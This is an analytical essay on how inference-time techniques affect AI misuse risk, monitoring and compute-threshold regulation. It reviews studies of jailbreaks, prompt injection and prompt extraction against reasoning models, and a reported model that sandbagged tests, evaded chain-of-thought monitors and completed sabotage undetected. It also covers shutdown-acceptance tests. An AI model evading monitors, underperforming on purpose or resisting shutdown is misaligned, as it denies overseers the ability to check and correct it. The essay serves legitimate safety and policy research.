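*Small models, big threats* (Puri, 2026) examines models with fewer than 30 billion weights, which people can increasingly run on their own computers. Puri, a researcher at RAND, collected benchmark results for more than 5,000 open models and found that the model size needed to average 35% on six tests had fallen about tenfold in a year. Puri cautions that developers may have tuned some models to do well on these tests. The best score on the leaderboard was 52%, so the result shows that small models were quickly gaining moderate ability, but it doesn't show that they had caught up with the frontier.

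Puri then estimated the computing power needed for several kinds of harmful campaign, including disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes. For each, Puri took a real case, broke it into pieces of text, audio or images, measured the computing power needed to generate each piece on an older data-centre chip, and varied the assumptions thousands of times. Most estimates were within the capacity of that chip or of a high-end Apple desktop processor. Ten of the older chips, which cost a few thousand dollars in total on eBay, would meet even the upper estimates for every campaign.

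This shows that the computing is affordable, but a successful campaign needs more than computing. Puri concedes that nobody has fully proved models of this size are good enough for all of these campaigns. Some evidence suggests they are good enough for persuasion. Puri cites a 2025 experiment by Hackenburg and colleagues in which models with as few as 7 billion weights were about as politically persuasive as many larger ones.

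The estimates also give less reason to worry about one more efficiency method. If a person can already generate a whole disinformation campaign on a second-hand chip, cutting the computing required by another 60% makes the campaign only slightly easier. Puri's main concern, however, is that rules based on large amounts of computing power do not cover these models at all. Tightening the rules would not help much, because ordinary research and business uses need more computing than the harmful campaigns do. With the computing power for one typical biomedical experiment, someone could produce hundreds of millions of pieces of fake content.

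When someone runs a small model privately, the loss of oversight matters more than the price. Every request to a hosted model passes through the provider's servers, so the provider can notice that one customer has sent 10,000 similar requests, close the account, or add a filter. When someone runs downloaded weights on their own machine, the prompts and answers stay on that machine. The model may still refuse some requests because of its training, but the user can try again indefinitely or retrain the model until it stops refusing, and nobody can recall the copy.

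Puri points out that when OpenAI shuts down accounts it has linked to cyberattacks, offline models become more attractive to the account holders. By this reasoning, a technique that lets a model run well enough on a private machine could increase misuse even if it saved no money, because banned users would no longer need the provider. Renting chips in a data centre falls between using a provider and using a private machine, since the rental company usually knows who is paying but has no routine reason to read the prompts.

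How much this matters depends on the gap between the private model and the hosted one. Someone whose requests would trigger the hosted model's safeguards gains whatever the best model on their own hardware can do, but a 30-billion-weight model can still do far less than a frontier system. Switching to a private model doesn't help people who can already get everything they want from the hosted one without being noticed.

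### One method and the general fall in prices

Prices are falling quickly regardless of what any one research team does. In *The plunging price of thought*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Roodman (2026) estimates that the cost of a given level of AI performance has fallen about 47% a quarter since 2023, or thirteenfold a year. The estimate is based on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games of skill.

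At that rate, prices fall by 10% in about two weeks, so an attacker who waited that long would save as much as one who adopted the early-stopping method. Waiting four months would match the saving from merging, and waiting seven months would match the saving from TokenProbe. This is a good reason to think that a single modest efficiency paper adds little risk. The argument is weaker for a method that saves as much as TokenProbe (76%), because seven months can be a long time for defenders and an attacker could combine the method with the lower prices.

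Prices fall partly because researchers keep finding ways to get the same answers with less computation. Each paper's effect is small, but the effects add up, so the field as a whole still bears some responsibility for misuse that lower prices allow. But one team that withheld its paper would barely slow the trend, and people would lose the cheaper medical advice, tutoring and research that its method might have made possible.

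The prices companies pay have fallen more slowly than Roodman's measure. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest 'crack in the thesis' for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites data from the payments company Ramp showing that the effective price firms pay per token fell 41% between March and September 2026. The measures differ because firms often move to better models instead of buying last year's performance for less. A newer model can even be both cheaper and more capable. Zeng and colleagues list OpenAI's prices for 24 September 2026, when a million output tokens cost $30 from GPT-5.5 and $20 from GPT-5.6 Sol, which had done much better on a test of exploiting software flaws.

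Falling token prices may not help people who avoid providers. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that token prices have fallen this year while the cost of renting AI chips has risen. Someone who runs an open-weight model on rented chips, out of a provider's sight, pays the rent rather than the token price, so falling token prices overstate how much cheaper unmonitored use has become. A method that gets more answers from each hour on a rented chip is therefore worth more to that person than to an ordinary customer.

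Lower prices can also lead people to use more computation. Tran and colleagues note that their token-saving search method could still increase total computation, depending on how people adopt it. An attacker might likewise attack more targets instead of spending less.

### Defenders, skills and materials

Defenders save money too, and an attacker cannot exploit a flaw that the program's owner has already found and fixed. Pilz and colleagues add that large companies can run more copies of their models than anyone else, so they can keep an advantage in defence even after others' models are just as good.

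This reply works best where a defender can fix the problem once. A bank can't permanently stop its customers from believing cloned voices, so it has to keep screening calls or warning people, while a fraudster needs only a few successes. Pilz and colleagues expect the balance between attack and defence to vary a great deal between fields, and warn that even a very capable protein-prediction model might not easily find a cure for a toxic agent designed with a weaker one. Puri notes that many firms lack the money or staff to use defensive tools even where such tools would work. Lower token prices help only with the lack of money.

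How much the saving matters also depends on what else the attacker needs. In biology, shorter chains of thought don't reduce the cost of the laboratory work. If a project needs $50,000 of equipment and $100 of tokens, halving the token bill lowers the total cost by about 0.1%. Puri recommends protecting the physical inputs, as do Pilz and colleagues, for instance by screening orders for synthetic DNA. These controls would work equally well at any token price. But if tokens are such a small part of the cost, their price was never a barrier to this kind of attack, and safety has to depend on the physical controls and on what the model can and will explain.

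## Claims that more reasoning makes models safer

Some researchers argue that inference-time techniques also make models safer in ways that offset part of their misuse risk, mainly because people can read a model's reasoning and catch problems, and because a model that reasons for longer is more likely to detect that something is wrong with a request. There is some evidence for both. But most of the benefit depends on whoever runs the model wanting these safeguards, so it doesn't apply to an attacker running a downloaded model.

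### Readable steps

Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) made an early version of the first argument in *Tree of Thoughts*. Their method is a search in which the model rates its own partial solutions. In the Game of 24, it rates each one "sure", "maybe" or "impossible" according to whether it can lead to 24, and the search continues from the five best. GPT-4 solved 74% of a set of fairly hard games this way, compared with 4% when it wrote a single chain of thought. Even with 100 separate chains per game, at least one was right in only 49% of games.

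In a paragraph on broader impact, Yao and colleagues warn that later versions of their method that interact with people or the outside world could facilitate harmful uses. But they add that the method makes a model's decisions easier to interpret, because the steps are in readable language. They didn't test whether a reader could catch harmful behaviour, but they did use the steps to find an error in their crossword experiment. The model sometimes rejected a correct partial solution, and they traced one such mistake to "agend", an obsolete word that GPT-4 took for a misspelling of "agenda". An attacker whose search for an exploit kept failing could use the steps in the same way to debug it.

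In *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano (2023) argued for publishing what models and agents can do, even if this speeds up AI progress. One of his reasons was that agents built from language models are "an unusually safe way to build powerful AI systems". Such an agent divides a task into steps that people understand, so they can see what it is doing and intervene at many points. A better scaffold also lets developers reach a given level of ability with a weaker model, and Christiano considers weaker models less likely to deceive the people who train them.

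The other part concerned what Christiano called an overhang. If people neglect scaffolds now, they may improve them very quickly later, when the underlying models are more dangerous. Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day now through better agents would give back half a day later on, and that a day of safety research is worth about twice as much once AI systems are very powerful, so the trade would break even. But Christiano was sympathetic to estimates from 0 to 0.9 days for the amount given back, so the answer could go either way. Christiano was therefore ambivalent about improving agents, and strongly discouraged doing it as a safety strategy because other researchers would make the same improvements anyway.

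Readers of the post objected that developers would find it easier to train agents end to end, by rewarding them for finished tasks, and that nothing in this training would keep the agents' steps understandable. One predicted that chains of thought would become less faithful to what the model was doing. Another thought that working on scaffolds now would teach people to build more powerful agents later. Christiano replied that models already did much better when they reasoned in text and used tools, and he expected these advantages to grow. Both sides were partly right. OpenAI now trains its models to reason through reinforcement learning, as the critics expected, but the models still write long chains of thought and use tools.

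The post is mostly about AI systems taking over, and its arguments apply unevenly to misuse. Readable reasoning steps help only if the reader wants to prevent harm. Getting the same ability from a weaker model increases misuse risk, because someone who can't get the best model may be able to use one they can download instead. The overhang argument applies best, since defenders should find out early if a scaffold can make existing models much more dangerous. But that is a reason to measure what scaffolds do on dangerous tasks and publish the results. Defenders learn very little from a paper that releases a new scaffold with only mathematics scores.

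### OpenAI's test of longer reasoning

The second argument has more direct evidence. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) varied how long two OpenAI models, o1-preview and o1-mini, reasoned under attack. The results are more interesting because the models had no extra training against the attacks, and making models bigger had done little to help them resist attacks.

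Most of their tests had an unambiguous right answer. In one group, they told the model to ignore any text between two markers, let an attacker write that text, and then asked a mathematics question. The attacker succeeded if the model gave a particular wrong answer, such as 42. In another group, the model had to answer a question from a web page that contained hostile instructions, an attack called prompt injection. In most of these tests, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned for longer.

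The results for harmful requests were mixed. When Zaremba and colleagues combined 35 known jailbreaks with 60 harmful prompts, longer reasoning improved the model's score almost steadily, even though they counted only the worst tenth of its responses to each prompt. But they found little evidence that longer reasoning helped against an automated attacker that could learn from its failures. The attacker had up to 25 tries and usually succeeded within a few, however long the model reasoned.

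They say the attacker often removed the harmful purpose from a question and asked for related information in neutral terms. Answering such a question may not break OpenAI's rules, so they argue that the grader was wrong to count it as a failure. This is a fair defence of the model, but it also shows a limit on how much reasoning can reduce misuse, because a model can't detect a bad intention that the user has left out.

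They also had forty people try to get o1-preview to break its rules on erotic content, illicit behaviour, extremism and self-harm. The testers, who didn't know which of five reasoning levels they faced, needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three and 22.6 at the highest. When the researchers tried successful prompts from each level on the others, the prompts worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. The average number of attempts at each level comes from only 20 successful prompts, so the exact figures are uncertain. Doubling the effort would put off some casual users, but it would matter much less to someone who can automate the attempts or needs only one working prompt.

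Longer reasoning also creates new weaknesses. One type of attack gets the model to reason less, which worked well on o1-mini and less well on o1-preview. Higher reasoning settings help on average, but at every setting except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the 5% of cases where the model reasoned longest than in cases of median length. Zaremba and colleagues think the model was stuck in unproductive loops in those longest cases.

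They anticipate the charge of "safetywashing", Ren and colleagues' 2024 term for presenting capability gains as safety gains. They reply that robustness on tests like theirs does not normally rise with capability, and that operators can have the model reason more when the stakes are high. This reply supports their claim that the safety gain is real, but it doesn't address whether that gain outweighs the extra help a more capable model gives to people who get past its refusals.

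### Twelve open-source models

In *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (July 2025), Wu, Xiang and colleagues repeated the experiment on 12 open-source reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion weights. They used budget forcing to set the reasoning length anywhere from 100 to 16,000 tokens. Besides prompt injection and harmful requests, they tested prompt extraction, in which a user tries to make the model reveal a secret from its instructions.

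They first judged only the final answer, as OpenAI had, and then checked whether the reasoning contained the harmful or secret material, since users of open-source models can read the reasoning. The table shows the share of attacks the models resisted as the limit rose.

| Attack | Judged by the final answer | Judged by the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | QwQ-32B rose from about 35% to 75% | R1-Qwen-14B fell from about 90% to below 20% |
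| Prompt extraction | QwQ-32B rose from about 60% to 80% | R1-Qwen-14B fell by roughly 60% |
| Harmful requests | Qwen3-8B stayed at about 70% | Models fell by 20 to 40% |

The final answers confirm the pattern OpenAI found. Reasoning helped the models follow explicit instructions, such as to ignore commands in a document, but did almost nothing to make them refuse harmful requests. It didn't make them refuse less often either, which is mildly reassuring about techniques that only lengthen reasoning.

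Wu and colleagues explain the fall in the other column with the formula for repeated attempts, counting each token of reasoning as an attempt. If every token has at least a 0.01% chance of revealing something harmful, the chance that the whole chain does so is at least about 10% for 1,000 tokens and 80% for 16,000. It is a strong assumption that the risk per token never falls below some minimum, because a model that has decided to refuse may spend the rest of its reasoning on wording the refusal. But the measured decline is in the direction the formula predicts.

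They add that a failure in the reasoning is not always a practical danger. Someone attempting prompt injection usually wants to change what the model finally does, so hostile text in the reasoning may be harmless. A leaked password is a loss wherever it appears. For harmful requests, the reasoning might contain detailed instructions even when the final answer is a refusal. It is less clear how often the reasoning contains anything a criminal could use, because they measured whether unsafe material appears, not whether it would work.

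Hiding the reasoning, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do, solves only part of the problem. Wu and colleagues simulated models that could call outside software while reasoning, and found that one model's resistance to unsafe calls fell from 100% to about 87% as the reasoning limit rose from 100 to 8,000 tokens. They also cite a competition in which people extracted hidden reasoning from both o1-preview and o1-mini at least ten times in fewer than 8,000 attempts.

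*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) proposes that inference compute adds more robustness when the parts of an attack resemble the model's training data, which would explain why extra reasoning helps some models more than others. It reports that models that were already robust gained more from extra compute, and that model size did not explain the difference. It advises training a model on attacks first, even lightly, and then letting it reason.

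If this is right, much of the safety benefit comes from training, and a new way to lengthen reasoning would not make every model safer. The benefit would also be fragile in open-weight models, because retraining a model to stop refusing would probably remove the trained behavior that extra reasoning builds on.

### When more compute makes behaviour worse

Longer reasoning can also change how a model behaves when nobody is attacking it. Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025), in *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, looked for tasks on which models do worse the longer they think. One task was a simple counting question, such as how many fruits you have if you have an apple and an orange, surrounded by irrelevant mathematics. Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from nearly 100% to between 85 and 90%. With five distractions and no set limit on its reasoning, DeepSeek R1 was right in about 70% of its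 shorter answers and 30% of its longer ones.

The researchers also ran 15 tests of attitudes that might matter for the safety of advanced AI. In one, they told the model that it would be unplugged and replaced by a better assistant, and asked whether it was okay with that. The rate at which Claude Sonnet 4 said yes fell from 60% to 47% as its reasoning grew longer. The rate rose from 72% to 76% for OpenAI's o3 and stayed at 71 to 72% for DeepSeek R1.

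This is weak evidence that reasoning makes models dangerous. Gema and colleagues focused on this test because it had the clearest pattern. Most of the others showed flat or noisy trends, and with so many combinations of tests and models, a few trends could appear by chance. The model also only states a preference in its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4 often questioned whether its preference was real. The test doesn't measure whether the model would help a criminal. The result matters more as a warning about testing, because a developer who checked Claude Sonnet 4 only with its reasoning switched off would have got a misleadingly good score.

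When a system produces several answers and chooses one, the choice is commonly assumed to be more reliable if the answers vary. In *Less Diverse, Less Safe*, Nahin, Askari and colleagues (2026) describe an automated attack that makes the answers more alike and more likely to comply, leaving few safe ones to choose from. They tested it on 520 harmful requests with both best-of-eight sampling and a tree search.

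With sampling, the attack succeeded on Llama 3.1 8B 46.5% of the time, compared with just under 40% for the best of three earlier attacks. With search, it succeeded 96.7% of the time, compared with 83.1% for the best earlier attack. Successful prompts also worked on commercial models, although OpenAI's o3-mini complied with at most 34% of them. Raising the number of samples to 16 did not effectively reduce the danger.

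These numbers show that producing many answers doesn't protect a model against someone who designs prompts with the selection step in mind. They don't show that sampling makes a model less safe, because Nahin and colleagues mainly compare attacks with each other, always with sampling or search switched on. We therefore can't tell how often the model would have complied if it had answered only once.

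The attack's success rate seems to depend on the scoring model that picks the answer. On Llama, it fell from 46.5% to 27% with a scoring model more focused on safety. A provider can choose such a model, as OpenAI could for its Pro settings, but an attacker running the same method can choose one that rewards compliance and then needs no special prompt to influence the selection.

### What a monitor can read

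The argument about readable reasoning matters more now than when Yao and colleagues made it, because developers now use software to read what their models write. In the GPT-5.5 card, OpenAI reports how well another model, GPT-5 Thinking, could infer facts about GPT-5.5's behaviour from its chain of thought. The score reflects both the share of problem cases GPT-5 Thinking catches and the share of innocent cases it clears, so a model can't score well by flagging everything.

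Monitorability generally improved as the chains got longer. Monitors that could read the reasoning did much better than monitors that saw only the model's actions and final answers. Longer chains were also harder for the model to manipulate. Across more than 13,000 tasks, OpenAI told models to control some feature of their reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words. When the chains were 50,000 characters long, GPT-5.2 Thinking managed this 0.5% of the time, GPT-5.4 Thinking 0.3%, and GPT-5.5 0.2%.

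Long reasoning doesn't always reflect how a model reached its answer, though. In one test with medical questions, GPT-5.5 was more likely to choose a diagnosis when the patient had suggested it. Its reasoning treated the suggestion cautiously, often considering whether it was a trap, and did not visibly use it as evidence, so the monitor reasonably concluded that the suggestion had made no difference. OpenAI classed this as a real loss of monitorability caused by less faithful reasoning. In a second health test, the error was in the monitor, which mistook an answer the model had only considered for the one it chose.

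These results count in favour of techniques that lengthen reasoning and against some that save money. If longer chains are easier to monitor, methods that cut a model's reasoning by half or more may remove some of the evidence available to a monitor. Methods that move the reasoning out of text and into the model's internal activations could remove nearly all of it. It is not certain that shortening makes monitoring harder, because OpenAI compared chains of different lengths but did not test methods that remove the repetitive parts. A team developing such a method could check by running the same monitor on the model with and without it. Exact speculative decoding should not make monitoring harder, since it leaves the probabilities of the reasoning unchanged.

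Parallel techniques make monitoring harder in a different way. They can produce more reasoning in total, but a monitor has to read every chain or risk missing the one that reveals misuse. It may also have to analyze the chains together, if a user has divided a harmful task among agents so that no single chain looks suspicious.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra can control its chain of thought better and is less likely to write down incriminating information. When OpenAI pushed it to evade the monitors, it could underperform on tests and sometimes complete sabotage tasks without being detected. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hides messages in innocent-looking text, so it thinks the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning.

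However, OpenAI found Astra significantly more robust than Sol to jailbreaks and prompt injection, and credits new training methods for the resistance to jailbreaks. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra also received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol. A model can therefore become harder to misuse while becoming harder to read, so anyone who claims that a technique "improves safety" needs to specify which kind of improvement they mean.

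Astra's recurrent-depth design may partly explain its lower monitorability. A model with this design passes its internal state through some of its layers repeatedly before it writes a token, so it can do more computation without writing anything down. OpenAI thinks the design is not the main cause. That is plausible, because Astra differs from Sol in many other ways, and its better control over its reasoning could come from being better at following instructions.

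But a model that can do more work silently has less need to do it in text. If Astra evades monitors mainly on tasks that need little written reasoning, this ability might increase the number of such tasks. The same would be true of any model that became more capable in other ways, so more evasion wouldn't by itself show that this design was the cause. To separate the causes, OpenAI would have to train two models that differ only in this design and give them the same monitoring tests.

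Recurrent depth is an architecture rather than an inference-only technique, because developers build it into a model and train the weights to work with it. It is relevant here because it may let a model use more inference compute without the longer chain of thought that makes monitoring easier. The finding that more reasoning helps monitors applies to reasoning in text and may not hold for inference compute in general.

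### Who controls the model

Most of these benefits depend on a provider. A provider can set a minimum amount of reasoning, hide the chain of thought from users while its own monitors read it, pick a scoring model that scores safe answers higher, and close an account when a monitor finds a problem. People who run an open-weight model make these choices themselves. They can shorten the reasoning if longer reasoning tends to make the model refuse, or read the reasoning for details missing from the final answer.

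Resistance to prompt injection is different, because the person running the model is the intended victim. A company that uses an open-weight model to read its email has good reason to let it reason for long enough to ignore hostile instructions, and an attacker who sends an email can't switch the reasoning off. This benefit doesn't depend on a large provider. But criminals who run agents would get the same protection. If a company planted misleading instructions on its network to confuse an intruding agent, longer reasoning might help the agent ignore them.

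Published information about capabilities also remains useful when an attacker has the weights and runs the model. Once evaluators have shown what a scaffold or a larger token budget can do, defenders can use the result to decide what to fix first.

With a hosted model, extra reasoning can strengthen refusals and still raise the risk of misuse. The attempts in OpenAI's human test correspond to about a 9.1% chance per attempt of getting past the refusals at the lowest level of reasoning and 4.4% at the highest. If extra inference also raises the chance that the model completes a hard hacking task from 5% to 30%, the figures AISI used as an illustration, the chance that one attempt gets past the refusals and completes the task rises from about 0.5% to 1.3%. The sixfold increase in the chance of completing the task outweighs the halved chance of getting past the refusals. For someone running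 a model that doesn't refuse, the chance of success rises from 5% to 30%.

These inputs come from different models and different ways of adding compute, so the result is not an estimate of real risk. It does show that the safety gain offsets the capability gain only if the technique reduces successful attacks on the safeguards by a larger factor than it improves the harmful work. This could easily happen with phishing emails, because a model can already write them well in one attempt and longer reasoning adds little except more chances to refuse. It is much less likely with long cyberattacks. Neither Zaremba and colleagues nor Wu and colleagues measured both refusals and dangerous ability on the same model at the same reasoning levels. A provider could do so with tests it already runs.

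## Laws and company frameworks that look mainly at the trained model

If a new inference-time technique makes a model more dangerous, it is often unclear whether anyone has to test the model again. The main AI laws in Europe and California cover models based on the amount of computation used to train them, which an inference-time technique does not change. Some of the duties on developers take account of how people run a model, but these duties rarely apply to the person who invents the technique.

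### What the thresholds count

Under Article 51 of the EU's AI Act, a general-purpose model is "presumed to have high-impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (arithmetic steps, such as one multiplication). The law then treats the model as posing systemic risk, and its provider must assess and reduce that risk. The EU amended the Act in 2026, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated that October, but Ansari's September survey lists the presumption as in force.

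The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) count the first large training run, later fine-tuning, and the generation of training data toward a model's total computation. If a developer has a model write 100 answers and trains on the best ten, the computation for all 100 counts, but none of it counts when a customer has the finished model write 100 answers and uses the best one.

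The Commission can also designate a model based on its capabilities or impact, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. A model below the threshold that became dangerous with long inference could therefore come under the rules, but only after somebody noticed the danger and the Commission acted.

California's SB 53, as enacted in September 2025, sets its threshold at 10^26 operations, counting the original training run plus any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer. The strictest duties apply only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million. Ord (2025) points out in *Inference Scaling and AI Governance* that the EU's existing law would allow it to move to a test based on capabilities, while California's would not.

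Training compute is a crude measure of danger, but it is easy to use. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, give this ease of use as the main reason for keeping it, although they count heavy inference among the ways to get around a training-compute threshold. A developer can estimate training compute before training starts, whereas inference compute depends on what each user does later.

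The experts who drafted the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice worry instead that the threshold will soon cover too many models. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents* page, they write that they expected the systemic-risk duties to apply to about 5 to 15 providers, but hundreds of models may pass 10^25 within a few years. Raising the threshold would solve that problem but also exempt more of the models that extra inference could make dangerous.

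### Rules that do reach inference

Inference gets much more attention above the threshold. The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) describes one way for providers to meet their duties under the Act. Signing it is voluntary, but the duties are binding. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reports that the duties include measures against cybersecurity risks. From August 2, the Commission could fine providers up to 3% of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reports that in November the Commission questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents.

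Signatories to the safety chapter agree to consider the software around a model and "the computing resources available at inference time", as far as they can reasonably foresee them. They run quick evaluations at trigger points they define in advance, which can include a level of inference compute. For full evaluations, they must use state-of-the-art elicitation and match what realistic attackers could get out of the model.

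They also monitor the model after release. If they have reason to think their case for accepting the risk no longer holds, they must repeat the full assessment. New tools or more inference compute could give them such a reason if they materially change the model's capabilities.

Ansari is therefore right that the EU's threshold leaves out inference, but the duties that apply once a model crosses it do cover inference. How much those duties achieve depends on the providers. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that providers decide for themselves how much risk is acceptable, although they must set their risk tiers in advance. Inference compute is also only one of several suggested trigger points, and a provider could choose others. Signatories need not repeat an assessment that is still appropriate, so OpenAI could use the ordinary model's results for Pro where the difference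 is small.

Companies' own frameworks focus on testing before release, as Goemans and colleagues observe. But the versions in use in 2025 had some room for inference-time gains:

- OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covered significant changes in how the company deployed an existing model, if they made its earlier safety report inapplicable. It called for testing at the highest-capability settings with the best available scaffolds.
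- Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy required a full assessment of a model that was notably more capable than the last one assessed. Six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and elicitation counted as enough.
- Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework aimed to give models suitable scaffolding during tests, so that the results would also cover systems that people were likely to build with them.

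The companies revise these documents often, so any of these rules may change. Anthropic's was the easiest to apply to outside scaffolds, because an assessment could come due after a set time even if nobody had noticed a particular improvement. But six months is a long time to leave a published scaffold untested, because attackers can copy it the same day.

### A scaffold that doubles a success rate

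Suppose an outside developer publishes a free scaffold that raises a model's success rate on a set of hacking tasks from 15% to 30%. The scaffold is only code, so the model's training compute stays the same, and the model is no closer to either threshold.

In the EU, someone who modifies a model can become the provider of the modified version. As a guide, the Commission asks whether the modification used more than a third of the original training compute. For a model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations, the threshold would be 10^25 operations. The scaffold used no training compute, so its author has no duty under these rules to test anything. Even fine-tuning would rarely come close to the threshold, since Davidson and colleagues found that it typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

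The table shows who would have to reassess the model's systemic risk under the EU rules.

| Who | Duty to reassess |
|---|---|
| The scaffold's author | None |
| A company selling an agent built on the scaffold | None for the model, though rules for AI systems may apply |
| Developer of a hosted model above the threshold | Yes, if the gain undermines its case for accepting the risk |
| Developer of an open-weight model above the threshold | The same, but it cannot recall copies |
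| Developer of a model below the threshold | None, unless the Commission designates the model |

California's SB 53 requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. A scaffold built by someone else doesn't modify the model, so it probably wouldn't trigger a report. But the law also requires large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish. If a company's framework calls for reassessment after a large gain from scaffolding, the company could break the law by skipping the reassessment.

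Even a developer with a duty to reassess might reasonably conclude that it has nothing new to test if it had already reached 35% with its own scaffold, since its earlier assessment would cover the outside scaffold. But if it had measured 15% and judged the model safe only below 25%, it would need to rerun the tests and decide whether its safeguards were still adequate.

The developer would also have to find out that the scaffold existed. The Code of Practice lists web searches and literature reviews among the ways to gather information about a risk, so a developer would have little excuse for missing a popular scaffold, though it could easily miss an obscure one.

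The largest gap in these rules is for capable models below the thresholds. *The Inference Gap* (Caparelli Piochi, ICML 2026 poster) gives the example of DeepSeek-R1, which matched the reported performance of OpenAI's o1 although its training took about 3.5 × 10^24 operations, roughly a third of the EU threshold. This shows that the threshold can miss a strong model, but it is weaker evidence about inference-time techniques, because DeepSeek had trained R1 to reason at length.

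### Ord's argument in both directions

In February 2025, Ord gave a rule of thumb for comparing inference with training, measured in powers of ten:

effective compute = training compute + 0.7 × increase in inference

A model trained with 10^24 operations and run with 10,000 (10^4) times the usual inference compute has an effective compute of 24 + 0.7 × 4 = 26.8. It would perform almost like a model trained with 10^27 operations, although its training compute was well below both legal thresholds.

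The result depends heavily on the 0.7. In the October version, Ord cites an estimate that ten times as much inference is worth 3 to 10 times as much training, which puts the same model between about 10^26 and 10^28. Gains also often level off after inference has grown by a few powers of ten, so some models would never reach those levels.

Money is a further limit, at least for everyday use. If an answer normally costs one cent, 10,000 times the inference costs $100.

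The same expense led Ord to a more reassuring argument, that open or stolen weights would be less useful to anyone without a lot of computing power. Downloading or stealing a model saves the cost of training it, but the user still has to pay to run it. If good performance requires 100 times as much inference, running the model accounts for most of the cost of using it widely.

Ord softened both arguments in October. Ord had written in February that heavy inference would "derail" governance by training compute, but now wrote that it would "potentially undermine" it and would reduce the value of open and stolen weights only "somewhat". Ord added that the thresholds may be worth keeping, because models with the most training can use extra inference too and will probably remain the most capable.

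The most important change for misuse is a new exception for people who need high performance on only a few tasks. Ord acknowledges that they do not have to pay to run a model at scale. For them, inference scaling increases the number of models that are good enough. Ord's example is finding information needed to acquire chemical or biological weapons. Hacking would be a better example, since AISI found large gains from extra tokens on hacking tasks and almost none on medical questions.

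AISI's costs suggest that the exception applies to many cyberattacks. A 100-million-token run with the open-weight model GLM-5.2 cost about $46, which almost any criminal could afford. Ord's original argument still holds for large-scale attacks, since 10,000 such runs would cost $460,000.

### Whether inference narrows the gap

Goemans and colleagues conclude nearly the opposite about open-weight models. They argue that inference scaling narrows the gap between open and proprietary models, so attackers can get what they need from an open one without defeating a company's safeguards. In one of their examples, a Qwen model with 4 billion weights repeatedly combined its own answers and performed about as well as OpenAI's o3-mini. In another, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Gemini 3, generally the better model, on several benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens.

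These examples show that a weaker model with extra inference can catch up with a stronger one without it. But people who use the stronger model can buy more inference too. On AISI's hacking tasks, newer models gained more from large token budgets than older ones did. If the best closed models also gain the most from long runs, inference scaling could widen their lead. The mathematics results from Tran and colleagues suggest the opposite, since search helped a 3-billion-weight model more than a 7-billion-weight one.

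An evaluator could test this by giving the best open-weight and closed models the same hacking tasks at $1, $10, $100 and $1,000 per attempt, with safeguards switched off. If the difference in success rates shrank as spending rose, that would support Goemans and colleagues. If it stayed the same or grew, their examples would look like special cases.

Ord's argument depends on a different result from the same experiment, the price at which the open-weight model becomes useful for an attack. At $50, the cost of inference would protect almost nobody, but at $50,000 most criminals could not afford to use the model this way, even if it had nearly caught up with the best closed one. Both sides could therefore be right about different attackers.

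### Testing for what an attacker can afford

Goemans and colleagues propose an elicitation standard based on an attacker's resources. Finding the most a model could ever do becomes harder as people invent new scaffolds, so the developer would instead estimate what "an actor with given resources" could get from the model in a given time. For example, it might test what a criminal group could do with $10,000, two good programmers and a month. The choice of attacker would determine the token budget and how much work the developer puts into the scaffold.

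This is more useful than testing at an arbitrary budget, and it would help with the published scaffold. The developer would have to act if the scaffold let the same group do something seriously harmful that it could not do before. But the result would go out of date whenever a free scaffold appeared or prices fell. Goemans and colleagues therefore suggest that developers keep testing models after release and watch code repositories, research papers and agent leaderboards for new methods.

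Another proposal is to govern systems as well as models. Under it, a company that sells an agent much more capable than the model inside it should run its own safety tests and add safeguards. The proposal would exempt most companies, but the few it should cover would be hard to identify, and a free scaffold may not come from a company at all.

Caparelli Piochi suggests three additions to the EU's Code of Practice:

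- Providers would declare the largest reasoning budget available on each call to a model.
- They would run dangerous-capability tests at that budget.
- For high-risk uses, they would keep the full chains of thought and show them to auditors on request.

The second proposal would have prevented the problem with OpenAI's two Pro releases, because OpenAI would have had to test the setting it was selling. But a limit on each call is a poor guide to how many tokens an agent will use over hundreds of calls. AISI's results depended on the total tokens used for a task, so developers should also declare that total and test their models at it.

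Adding inference to the training total, as some critics might prefer, would hardly ever change whether a model crossed a threshold. DeepSeek-R1 uses about 37 billion weights for each token, which takes roughly 7 × 10^10 operations. A run of 100 million tokens therefore takes about 7 × 10^18 operations, around 1/500,000 of the model's training compute. Caparelli Piochi writes that the total inference of agents can far exceed training compute, which may be true of all a model's users together but not of a single attack.

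### Cost, privacy and enforcement

Testing with large budgets costs more, but testing at several budgets need not cost much more than testing only at the largest. If an agent solves a task after 30 million tokens in a run with a limit of 100 million, it would probably have failed with a limit of 10 million and succeeded with one of 50 million. One long run can therefore show the result at each lower limit, provided the agent doesn't change its approach when it knows the limit. A large developer could easily afford a few hundred dollars a run. Staff who can build good scaffolds are probably a bigger expense, and smaller developers may not have them.

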